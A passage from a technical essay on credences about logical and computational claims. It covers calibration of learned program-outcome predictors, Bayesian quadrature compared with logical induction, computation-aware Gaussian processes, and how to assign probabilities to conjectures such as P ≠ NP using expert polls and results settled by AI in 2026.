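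In Stoll and colleagues' test, the best graph network closed 48 per cent of the gap on the smaller formulas. The best method based on SATzilla's features, which predicts the difference in running time between each pair of solvers, closed 38 per cent on those formulas and 51 per cent on the full collection. Another method, which predicts only which solver will be fastest, scored −44 per cent on the smaller formulas, worse than always using the same solver. For example, if solver A beats solver B by one second on nine formulas and loses by 1,000 seconds on a tenth, A is usually faster, but always choosing A takes 991 seconds longer in total than always choosing B. The selector therefore needs credences about the size of the difference, as in the earlier calculations of which computation to run.

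### Guessing a program's output or working it out

A person who hasn't run a program is in the same position as Savage's bettor. In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Zaremba and Sutskever trained a neural network to read short programs one character at a time and write their output. It learned to add two nine-digit numbers with 99 per cent accuracy. In 2024, researchers tested language models on CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions. GPT-4 predicted about 81 per cent of the outputs correctly when it reasoned step by step, and fewer when it answered immediately. Both systems are now far behind the best models.

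The two ways of answering involve different kinds of uncertainty. A model that writes out the value of every variable after every line has run the program, though more slowly and less reliably than a computer would. The remaining uncertainty is about whether it made a mistake. If each step is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a trace of 500 steps is entirely correct with probability about 0.61. A model that answers immediately assigns a probability to the result of a computation it hasn't carried out. The difference is a matter of degree, because a network also computes something in a single pass and may be able to run a three-line function without writing anything down.

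*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) comes closer to testing credences about unperformed computations. Rathnasuriya and Yang trained seven models to read a program submitted to a coding contest and predict, without running it, one of four results: no defect, wrong output, a runtime error or a timeout. The models' accuracy ranged from 76 to 85 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for always predicting wrong output, the most common result.

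Here researchers measured calibration as well as accuracy. They sort predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy,

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $n$ is the total number of predictions. The table combines results from *Beyond Confidence* and a companion paper, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *When to Answer and When to Defer*.

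| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average squared error of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 84.4% | 9.7 points | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 79.8% | 2.9 points | 0.130 |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | 77.9% | 2.3 points | 0.137 |

The most accurate of the three models is the worst calibrated, although it has the lowest squared error. Calibration errors are also much larger in some groups of programs than on average. For DeepSeek-Coder, confidence and accuracy differed by 29 points in the worst group, which may have contained few programs.

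Researchers can often reduce the calibration error afterwards by relabelling the model's confidence levels. If a model is right in only 70 of the 100 cases where its confidence is 0.9, they can replace 0.9 with 0.7. But this doesn't identify the 30 mistakes. If the relabelling keeps the predictions in the same order, a user who accepts only the most confident fifth will accept the same predictions as before. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that relabelling often improved calibration a great deal but barely improved the choice of which predictions to trust. In the companion paper they instead tried a method that learns to estimate correctness from the model's raw outputs. It reduced the calibration error to about one point, and the models were over 90 per cent accurate when they could decline to answer for a fifth of the programs. The training and test examples both came from the contest's programs,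 so these figures may not carry over to other code.

The label "timeout" is related to the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Running a program until a time limit shows whether it stops by then, but a timeout could mean either an endless loop or a slow program. About 15 per cent of the contest programs timed out, so a model could predict timeouts poorly and still have high overall accuracy.

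Learning to predict whether a program halts would raise a further difficulty in labelling the training examples. A researcher can correctly label a program that halts by running it until it stops. But a program that is still running might halt later, and only a proof can show that it never will. The examples labelled "never halts" would therefore all be programs simple enough for someone to prove that they don't halt.

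### What comes from the training examples

Part of a learned predictor's prior would be reasonable for any formula. Renaming the variables, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout, never affects satisfiability. A formula with ten variables can have up to $2^{10}\times10!$ versions of this kind, about 3.7 billion, and a reasoner who has solved one knows whether the others are satisfiable. Sun and colleagues use part of this symmetry when they train their network to make matching predictions for a formula and for the version with every sign reversed. As with the symmetry of the integrand $f$, a person can prove these relations once and apply them everywhere. But symmetry only requires certain credences to be equal and doesn't determine their values.

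A learned predictor also depends on the examples it was trained on. Half of NeuroSAT's formulas are satisfiable because the generator produces them in pairs, one satisfiable and one not. Half of random 3-SAT formulas are satisfiable because researchers choose the number of clauses to get that proportion. A programmer can often check whether an integrand is smooth, but usually can't tell from a formula which collection of solved examples it resembles.

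Training also requires correct answers, so the examples are problems that someone could solve. About 40 per cent of Stoll and colleagues' formulas came from generators. To keep these difficult but solvable, the researchers kept only settings that produced at least one formula Kissat could solve in 1 to 5,000 seconds. Some of these formulas encode attacks on cryptographic hash functions, and the researchers made them easier by using fewer rounds of scrambling and revealing some of the input. A predictor trained on the weakened versions has no examples of the full-strength problem, which may be hard even on average.

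For random 3-SAT, there is some evidence that this doesn't matter much, because accuracy stayed roughly constant as the formulas grew towards the largest that solvers could handle. Anyone who uses a learned credence for larger formulas assumes that the pattern continues, and can't test that assumption on those formulas until a solver can decide them.

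## What logical inductors and numerical methods guarantee at a finite time

Bayesian quadrature and logical induction can both give credences for a long list of similar claims, so we can compare them on the same task. Take the integrals

$$I_n=\int_{-3}^{3}\exp\left(-\sin^2(nx)-x^2\right)dx,\qquad n=1,2,3,\dots$$

The third is the integral $F$ from the earlier examples. On day $n$, the reasoner needs a credence that $I_n$ exceeds 1.2. Only $I_1$ does, at about 1.35. $I_2$ is about 1.15, and all later integrals equal 1.1433 to four decimal places, because the wave in the integrand then oscillates so fast that only its average height affects the result at that precision.

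### Thirteen evaluations of each integral

Suppose the reasoner evaluates each integrand at 13 equally spaced points and uses the Wiener prior, with a scale fitted to those 13 values. A computer does this almost instantly, so from the first day the reasoner has a credence for any integral on the list. The claim is false in every row of the table.

| $n$ | Estimate of $I_n$ | Standard deviation | Credence that $I_n$ exceeds 1.2 |
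|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.207 | 0.160 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.154 | 0.140 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.250 | 0.125 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 1.708 | 0.113 | over 0.99999 |
| 7 | 1.484 | 0.119 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 1.174 | 0.131 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 1.177 | 0.152 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.163 | 0.148 | 0.40 |

The estimate for $I_6$ is five standard deviations too high. The wave $\sin^2(6x)$ repeats every 0.524, close to the 0.5 spacing between points, so the points near the centre all fall close to peaks of the integrand.

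Quadrature has two guarantees that hold after any number of evaluations. One is that the error bars would have the right coverage, averaged over the prior, if the integrands were drawn from a Wiener process of known scale. These integrands are smooth waves, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

The other guarantee is a strict error bound. For the trapezoid rule with spacing $h$ and integrand $f$,

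$$|\text{error}|\ \le\ \sqrt{\int_{-3}^{3} f'(x)^2\,dx}\ \cdot\ \frac{h}{\sqrt2},$$

where $h/\sqrt2$ is the posterior standard deviation for a Wiener prior of scale 1. For $F$, the integral under the square root is about 3.0. The bound is therefore 0.61 with 13 evaluations and 0.12 with 61, in both cases far above the actual error.

To use the bound, the reasoner must know something about $f'$ that the evaluations can't establish. Calculating the figure of 3.0 requires another integral, but the formula for $f$ quickly gives the cruder limit $|f'(x)|\le(3+2|x|)e^{-x^2}$, which shows that this integral is below 19. With that limit, about 330 evaluations are enough to prove that $F$ is less than 1.2. For later integrals, the number of evaluations needed for such a proof grows roughly in proportion to $n$.

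### What a logical inductor does over the list

From $I_2$ onwards, every claim of the form "$I_n$ does not exceed 1.2" is provable, and a fast program can list these claims. The provability induction theorem therefore implies that a logical inductor's price on day $n$ for "$I_n$ exceeds 1.2" tends to 0, but it doesn't bound how long the price takes to become small. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore price "$I_n$ exceeds 1.2" at 99 cents on day $n$ for each of the first million days.

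No program can compute, for every sentence, when its price becomes reliable. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and name a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. Someone could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price falls short after the named day. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price tends to a limit below 1, so the price eventually falls short for some margin. This procedure would decide what is provable in arithmetic, which no program can do. A computable bound might still exist for a narrow class of sentences, such as those about these integrals, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't provide one.

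"Logical Induction" gives no running time for its algorithm either. It calls the running time "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, and elsewhere describes it as "abysmal". Much of the time goes to finding each day's prices by brute force. If the traders place orders on 20 sentences, the algorithm may have to check each set of prices against about a million combinations of true and false. Even if it tried only prices in whole cents, it would have about $10^{40}$ sets to consider, and it needs finer prices as the days pass.

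Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, accept a similar limitation for agents that make decisions. They say no theory can specify how an agent should best use ten hours on a particular computer, or what odds it should offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Their agent makes an endless series of choices and estimates the reward for each. It also considers hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a predicted reward. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

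Suppose one option pays the value of a remote binary digit of pi and the other pays a known amount. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit when the known amount is below 1/2 and the known amount when it is above 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the agent need not start with even odds. Bayesian quadrature provides odds from the start, but they come from a prior the user must supply.

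### Quadrature as a trader

An efficient numerical method can't outperform a logical inductor by an unlimited amount, subject to some conditions. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem. Let $q$ be the credence that quadrature gives a claim and $p$ the market's price, and let $b$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A trader can order $q-p$ shares, which means selling if the number is negative. Its gain is then

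$$(q-p)(b-p)=\tfrac12\left[(p-b)^2-(q-b)^2+(q-p)^2\right].$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the squared errors of the market and of quadrature, and the last term is never negative. So the trader's total gain is at least half the amount by which the market's total squared error exceeds quadrature's. If this excess grew without limit, the trader's gain would too.

The trader is efficient only if quadrature can compute its credence for the $n$th claim in time polynomial in $n$. The standard calculation with $N$ evaluations takes $O(N^3)$ time, so this holds if $N$ and the time for each evaluation are polynomial in $n$. The trader's order, $q-p$, changes continuously with the price, as the criterion requires.

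Limiting the trader's risk is harder. If proofs arrive slowly, a trader that bets on every claim may hold thousands of unsettled shares, and its lowest plausible net worth could fall without limit. It must therefore wait for some claims to settle before betting on more, so the argument rules out an ever-growing lead only on selections of claims spaced widely enough to allow this waiting. The trader's losses along the way must also be bounded, and they may not be if quadrature's lead swings back and forth by larger and larger amounts.

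Quadrature could still build up an enormous lead. The weights and budgets in the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues imply only that, on every day, the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ has gained less than $3\times2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the thousandth trader on the list, with a budget of one dollar, this bound is about $6\times10^{301}$ dollars. If that trader is the quadrature trader, which can gain at most a dollar per claim, then at one claim a day the bound would have no effect for more than $10^{301}$ days.

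### A trader that reads the formula

Suppose the market's prices are the quadrature credences in the table. A trader can estimate the integral by multiplying the average heights of the integrand's two factors. This gives about 1.1433 for every $n$, and the largest correction shrinks like $e^{-n^2}$. If the trader sells one share of each of the eight claims, it receives 4.80 dollars and never has to pay out.

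The values at the 13 points almost repeat whenever $n$ increases by 44, because 22 is very close to $7\pi$. High credences in false claims therefore keep recurring, and the trader's income has no limit. The trader can limit its risk by waiting for a proof that one claim is false before it sells a share in another. This argument is also an inference from the definitions, applied to a market that prices only these claims.

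The trader wins because quadrature uses the same number of points for every integral, while the wave's frequency increases. If the number of points grew in proportion to $n$, with several points per period, the estimates would stay accurate and the standard deviation would shrink. The credences in false claims would then fall fast enough to keep the trader's total income finite. A prior for waves of known frequency could also remove the trader's opportunity. The trader also needs integrands with a structure it can use. If the height of each integrand depended on the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, an efficient trader might find nothing useful in the formula.

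| | Bayesian quadrature | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Those about functions in the prior | Every sentence of a formal language |
| Credence on the first day | Depends on the prior and the evaluations | Can be anything |
| Computing time | Of order $N^3$ for $N$ evaluations | No stated figure, and far too long for practical use |
| Guarantee on a given day | Coverage on average over the prior, and an error bound if the user can limit $f'$ | A limit on traders' profits, usually too large to matter |
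| Learning from earlier answers | None, unless the user revises the prior | Traders that predict well gain influence |
| Guarantee in the long run | Accurate estimates of a continuous integrand as the spacing shrinks | No efficient trader can exploit the prices |

### Errors from an unfinished matrix calculation

The quadrature formulas assume that the computer solves its linear equations exactly. The posterior mean $z^\top K^{-1}y$ requires solving $N$ of them, which is easy for 13 evaluations. But Gaussian processes are also widely used to learn functions from noisy data, where $N$ can be very large. An exact solution generally takes on the order of $N^3$ operations, and for 57,247 data points $N^3$ is about $2\times10^{14}$. Practical software often approximates the solution and then treats the result as the exact posterior. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022) argue in *Posterior and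 Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* that this ignores the uncertainty that comes from limited computation.

Their method, a computation-aware Gaussian process, includes that uncertainty in the error bar. At each step it forms a weighted sum of the data, conditions on the result and improves an approximation $C_i$ to the matrix $K^{-1}$. For an integral, the variance after $i$ steps is

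$$\underbrace{z_0-z^\top K^{-1}z}_{\text{from limited data}}+\underbrace{z^\top(K^{-1}-C_i)z}_{\text{from limited computing}}=z_0-z^\top C_iz.$$

Each part contains $K^{-1}$, which would take too long to compute, but the $K^{-1}$ terms cancel when the parts are added. The method therefore computes the total exactly without computing either part. It takes time of order $N^2i$, which saves a lot of time when $i$ is much smaller than $N$.

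For example, suppose two evaluations have values with prior variance 1 each and covariance 0.5. The integral also has prior variance 1, and its covariance with each value is 0.8. The evaluations return 0.9 and 0.3.

| Calculation so far | Estimate | Variance from limited data | Variance from limited computing | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.147 | 0.853 | 1.000 |
| First value only | 0.72 | 0.147 | 0.213 | 0.360 |
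| Both values | 0.64 | 0.147 | 0 | 0.147 |

If the method started with the sum of the two values instead, it would reach the last row in one step. So the choice of weighted sums affects how quickly the uncertainty falls, as the choice of evaluation points does in quadrature.

Wenger and colleagues prove an error bound like the one for the trapezoid rule. At any new point, the error is at most the total standard deviation (with an allowance for noise) multiplied by the function's norm, which measures how rough the function is relative to the prior. The bound holds whenever the calculation stops, but the user needs to know an upper limit on the norm to use it.

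One experiment compared the computation-aware method with SVGP, a popular approximation that summarizes the data at a small set of chosen points. It used data sets with 5,287 to 57,247 training examples and ten repeated runs, each training on 90 per cent of the data and testing on the rest. Both methods used the same randomly placed points, and the other settings favoured SVGP. With more than a few points, the computation-aware method made more accurate predictions on every data set and gave higher probability to the correct values. But it also took more computing, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better when both get the same amount of computing.

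The results were closer in a comparison with conjugate gradients, a standard step-by-step method for solving linear equations. The two methods gave the same estimates and almost equally good error bars, but the computation-aware method needed about half the computing because it got its error bars from work it had already done.

Later versions need less computation. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) introduces a version whose computing time on parallel hardware grows in proportion to the number of data points. It outperformed SVGP and was faster on many data sets, though it needed larger graphics processors for more than a million data points. *Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process* (2024) applies the idea to robots with limited computing power and uses the extra uncertainty to design a stable controller. *Affine Tracing* (2026) still describes these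 methods as an emerging use of probabilistic algorithms for linear equations.

Wenger and colleagues note that a reasoner would get the same posterior by conditioning on the weighted sums alone. So the method treats unfinished calculation as missing data. The reasoner has the rest of the data in memory but does not use it, much as the Stooge's statistician did without an available fact.

### Forecasts of later credences

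In the example with two evaluations, the 0.213 in the second row is also the variance that the method assigns to the change in its estimate when it finishes. The standard deviation is about 0.46, and the estimate actually moves by 0.08. The expected change is zero at every step if the prior is right. A logical inductor meets a similar condition, but only in the long run.

Self-trust in a logical inductor covers much more than linear equations. A later credence may come from any reasoning the inductor has done by then, including reasoning about its own program. Some sentences need special treatment, such as a sentence stating that its own price on day 100 will be below 50 cents. If the inductor learned that this price would be at least 50 cents, it should give the sentence almost no credence, since the sentence would be false. If it learned only that the price would be extremely close to 50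 cents, its credence should be about 1/2. This problem doesn't arise for a computation-aware Gaussian process, because its prior doesn't cover claims about its own output.

Neither kind of forecast rules out every mistake. For $I_6$, the computer finishes the matrix calculation with all 13 values, so a computation-aware method would not widen the error bar, and its credence in the false claim would still be over 0.99999. A logical inductor must eventually stop making mistakes of this kind, but on any given day its forecast of its own later credence may be just as wrong.

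## From calibration on many problems to credence in one conjecture

Calibration is a property of a set of credences, not of a single one. If a predictor is calibrated on formulas from one generator, its credence in another formula from that generator is a good one to adopt. A famous conjecture such as P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, does not come from a generator. Before people can use the predictor's past success to judge its credence in the conjecture, they must decide which other statements the conjecture resembles.

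### One conjecture in several classes

Many candidates come from 2026, when AI systems settled a large number of old problems. The table lists ten well-known statements and how each turned out.

| Statement | Roughly what it says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | The number of primes stays close to its predicted value | True |
| Local smoothing | There is a limit to how sharply waves can focus | True |
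| Aaronson-Ambainis | Quantum computers gain little on yes-or-no questions about random data | True |
| Unique games | Good approximate answers to certain problems are hard to find | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | The permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications | True |
| Matrix exponent is 2 | Multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices takes about $n^2$ steps | False: about $n^{2.25}$ |
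| Exponential time hypothesis | 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables | False |
| Jacobian | Polynomial maps that pass a simple local test have polynomial inverses | False |
| Unit distance | Few pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | False |
| Polynomial Hirsch | A short path of edges joins any two corners of a polyhedron | False |

Terence Tao analysed the Jacobian counterexample in July, OpenAI announced the local smoothing proof in October, and Gil Kalai reported the failure of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November.

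Five of the ten are true. A reasoner who starts with a uniform prior over the fraction of such conjectures that are true, and then sees $k$ true ones among $n$, should give the next one a credence of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. For P ≠ NP this is 6/12, or 0.50. But P ≠ NP is a claim that a computing task is hard, and only four of the ten are claims of that kind: unique games, VP ≠ VNP, the exponential time hypothesis and, for quantum computers, Aaronson-Ambainis. Three of those four are true, which gives 4/6, or 0.67. Narrowing the class further to claims about how long ordinary computers need for SAT leaves only the exponential time hypothesis, and the credence becomes 1/3, or 0.33.

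Each narrower class gave a better credence that 100,000,007 is prime, because even the narrowest had millions of members. But the classes of conjectures most similar to P ≠ NP have almost no members.

Specialists don't use any of these figures. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the probability of P≠NP is closer to 99 per cent than to 50. In *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch 2002), Richard Karp, one of the founders of the subject, said the only supporting argument he could offer was that every attempt to find a fast algorithm for the hardest problems in NP had failed. Those failures are evidence about this particular conjecture, but they don't provide a frequency.

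### Why settled conjectures are a selected sample

The ten statements are also a poor sample of conjectures in general, because someone had to succeed in settling each of them. Let $p$ be the fraction of conjectures that are true, $a$ the chance that researchers settle a true one within some period, and $b$ the chance that they settle a false one. Then

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{settled})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

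Suppose 900 of 1,000 conjectures are true, and researchers prove 5 per cent of the true ones but refute 30 per cent of the false ones, because a single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture. They then settle 45 true conjectures and 30 false ones, so 60 per cent of the settled conjectures are true, compared with 90 per cent of all 1,000.

Nobody knows the real values of $a$ and $b$. The nearest thing to a base rate comes from OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed a few days later. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, some covering only special cases. Of those 372, 78 are counterexamples. The rest are general arguments, some of which may also refute a conjecture, so these figures don't give the share of conjectures that turned out false. They also leave out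 more than 3,600 problems on which the model had no result to publish.

Fame is another source of selection bias. A result that overturns a common belief attracts more attention than one that confirms it, so lists of famous results probably contain too many surprises.

### What people had said beforehand

A proper test of expectations needs credences recorded before the answer was known, and these are rare. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. He was sceptical, because he saw no strong argument for 2 or for a larger number. If his memory is accurate, this was a serious failure of expert confidence, but he wrote this after learning that the answer was 9/4.

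Researchers have recorded other expectations about conjectures. Bernhard Riemann called his hypothesis "very probable" in 1859, after what he described as some vain attempts at a proof. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published their conjecture in 2009. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof confirmed their prediction.

The record on computational hardness is mixed. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed several unproved assumptions, including the unique games conjecture and a strong form of the exponential time hypothesis. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident of them, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, one of these two had been proved and the other disproved. Paul Beame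 had said in a 2018 survey that P ≠ NP might well hold even if the strong hypothesis failed.

William Gasarch, who ran that survey, noted in his report that it had become harder to imagine a proof that L = RL, which means roughly that random choices don't help programs with very little memory. "Maybe it's not true!" he added. OpenAI's October release included a proof of L = RL, so slow progress was misleading in this case. Karp's argument for P ≠ NP also relies on a long run of failures.

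### Three polls on P versus NP

Gasarch has polled researchers three times, and all three samples were partly self-selected because of how he recruited respondents. For the 2002 report, he posted to theory newsgroups, emailed theorists whose addresses he had and asked the staff of the newsletter that published the results. For the second poll he used email and appeals on his blog, and for the third he advertised an online form on his blog and in his newsletter column. The table uses the combined results Gasarch reported in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

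| Published | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side | Expected an answer before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% | 62% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% | 53% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% | 66% |

Support for P ≠ NP rose from 61 to 88 per cent of all respondents, but barely changed among those who chose a side. The share rose because other answers disappeared, such as "don't know", which 22 people gave in 2002 and nobody gave in 2019. Gasarch thinks the field has matured, but also suspects that the online form discouraged unusual answers.

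In the last poll (Gasarch 2019), 99 per cent of the experts chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87 per cent of the others. Gasarch decided who had thought about the problem enough to count as an expert.

The share of respondents who vote for P ≠ NP doesn't measure their credence in it. If every respondent had a credence of 0.6, all of them would vote for it. The 109 votes also amount to fewer than 109 separate pieces of evidence, since most of the voters know the same theorems and the same failed attempts.

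### Whether P ≠ NP and when someone will prove it

Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how soon it will be proved. On 25 November 2026 Aaronson wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. His main reason was that AI had proved that the matrix multiplication exponent is greater than 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow repeated his long-held belief that he won't live to see a proof by a person or a machine. A proof must show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he sees no good approach. He compares setting language models to work on the problem to having many cavemen try to reach the moon.

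A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, so Fortnow would need to be confident that people couldn't find a proof in centuries either. Fortnow told Gasarch's 2019 poll that he would always say 50 years, because the date follows a Poisson distribution. If 50 years is the average wait and the rate of discovery is constant, the chance of an answer in the next ten years is

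$$1-e^{-10/50}\approx0.18,$$

however long the problem has already been open. Aaronson's change of mind amounts to a belief that the rate has risen.

Forecasts of when a problem will be solved have a poor record, with errors both early and late. Of the 79 people who answered Gasarch's question about timing in 2002, 17 expected an answer to P versus NP before 2020. In 2026 the forecasts were mostly too late. On 1 September Fortnow and Gasarch agreed that AI might not solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, for a while. A week later OpenAI announced a solution to the one on the Navier-Stokes equations (Gasarch 2026, *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*). In January Gasarch had expected the unique games conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years, but it took less than one (Gasarch 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). These failures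 give some support to Aaronson, though Fortnow maintains that none of the October results bring P versus NP any closer to an answer (Fortnow 2026, *Open No More*).

In his last poll, Gasarch asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine that three eminent theorists knocked at 3 a.m. to say someone had settled the problem, then left without saying which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 switched to P = NP, and Gasarch said he would too. The selection formula shows why switching can be reasonable. If someone has a credence of 0.99 in P ≠ NP, and thinks the chance of an answer this year is 0.001 if P ≠ NP and 0.1 if P = NP, the news should lower their credence in P ≠ NP to about 0.50.

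### Can a single conjecture have a probability?

Some people think that a credence in one conjecture is legitimate and that bets or scores can test it. This is straightforward when the prediction has a deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that Aaronson gave a probability of 0.8 to a proof of P ≠ NP by the end of 2030 and Fortnow gave 0.05. At the start of 2031, both could be scored by squared error. Aaronson's penalty would be 0.04 and Fortnow's 0.90 if a proof had been found, and 0.64 and 0.0025 if not. Stephen Fenner proposed something similar in 2002, when he said he would bet 5,000 dollars that nobody would settle the problem within 5 years, 1,000 for 10 years, 500 for 20 and 200 for 40. He would have won the first three bets. But he didn't state the odds, so we can infer from his stakes that his confidence fell with time, but not what his credences were.

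Credence in a conjecture's truth is harder to test this way. A bet on P ≠ NP pays only if someone settles the question, so a careful bettor would base the price on the credence they would have after learning that it had been settled. For the person in the last example, that is 0.50 instead of 0.99. Bets on whether a particular proof is correct avoid this problem because other people can check the proof. According to MIT News' *P vs. NP*, Aaronson bet his house in 2010 that a claimed solution was wrong.

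A single result is also weak evidence of who had the better credence. If P ≠ NP, someone who gave it 0.99 assigned the truth only 1.65 times as much probability as someone who gave it 0.6. Supporters of testing can answer that the same people have opinions about many conjectures, and their penalties add up even when the conjectures are unrelated. Those totals would identify good forecasters, but trusting those forecasters on P versus NP requires assuming that it resembles the questions they got right, which brings back the problem of choosing a class.

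On another view, such credences are legitimate but no standard makes one of them correct before a proof. Two well-informed people could give P ≠ NP credences of 0.9 and 0.99 without either making a mistake. After a proof, the best possible credence would have been 1, which is no help to anyone who has to choose a number now. The reply is that credences in related statements still constrain each other. The exponential time hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, so anyone who gave the hypothesis 0.8 and P ≠ NP 0.99 should have revised the second figure after the refutation to

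$$\frac{0.99-0.80}{1-0.80}=0.95.$$

The new algorithm is still far too slow to show that P = NP (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026), but this person's credence that P = NP has risen from 1 to 5 per cent. Someone who also started at 1 per cent but had given the Exponential Time Hypothesis a credence of only 0.5 would rise to 2 per cent. This reply defeats the claim that any set of credences is acceptable, but it only limits how credences fit together and leaves the starting figures open.

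The most sceptical view is that probability doesn't apply to P ≠ NP. It isn't the outcome of a chance process, and nobody can repeat it, so "99 per cent" may express only a strong feeling. Fortnow took this view of the timing of a solution in 2002, when he wrote that the answer might come in 5 years or 500 and that guessing was "meaningless". The sceptic is right that probably nobody has evidence that justifies choosing 0.99 over 0.98. However, even researchers who refuse to give a probability have to decide how to divide their time between the two possibilities. András Salamon, who believes that P ≠ NP, told Gasarch that he aims to spend one working day in ten exploring what would follow if P = NP.
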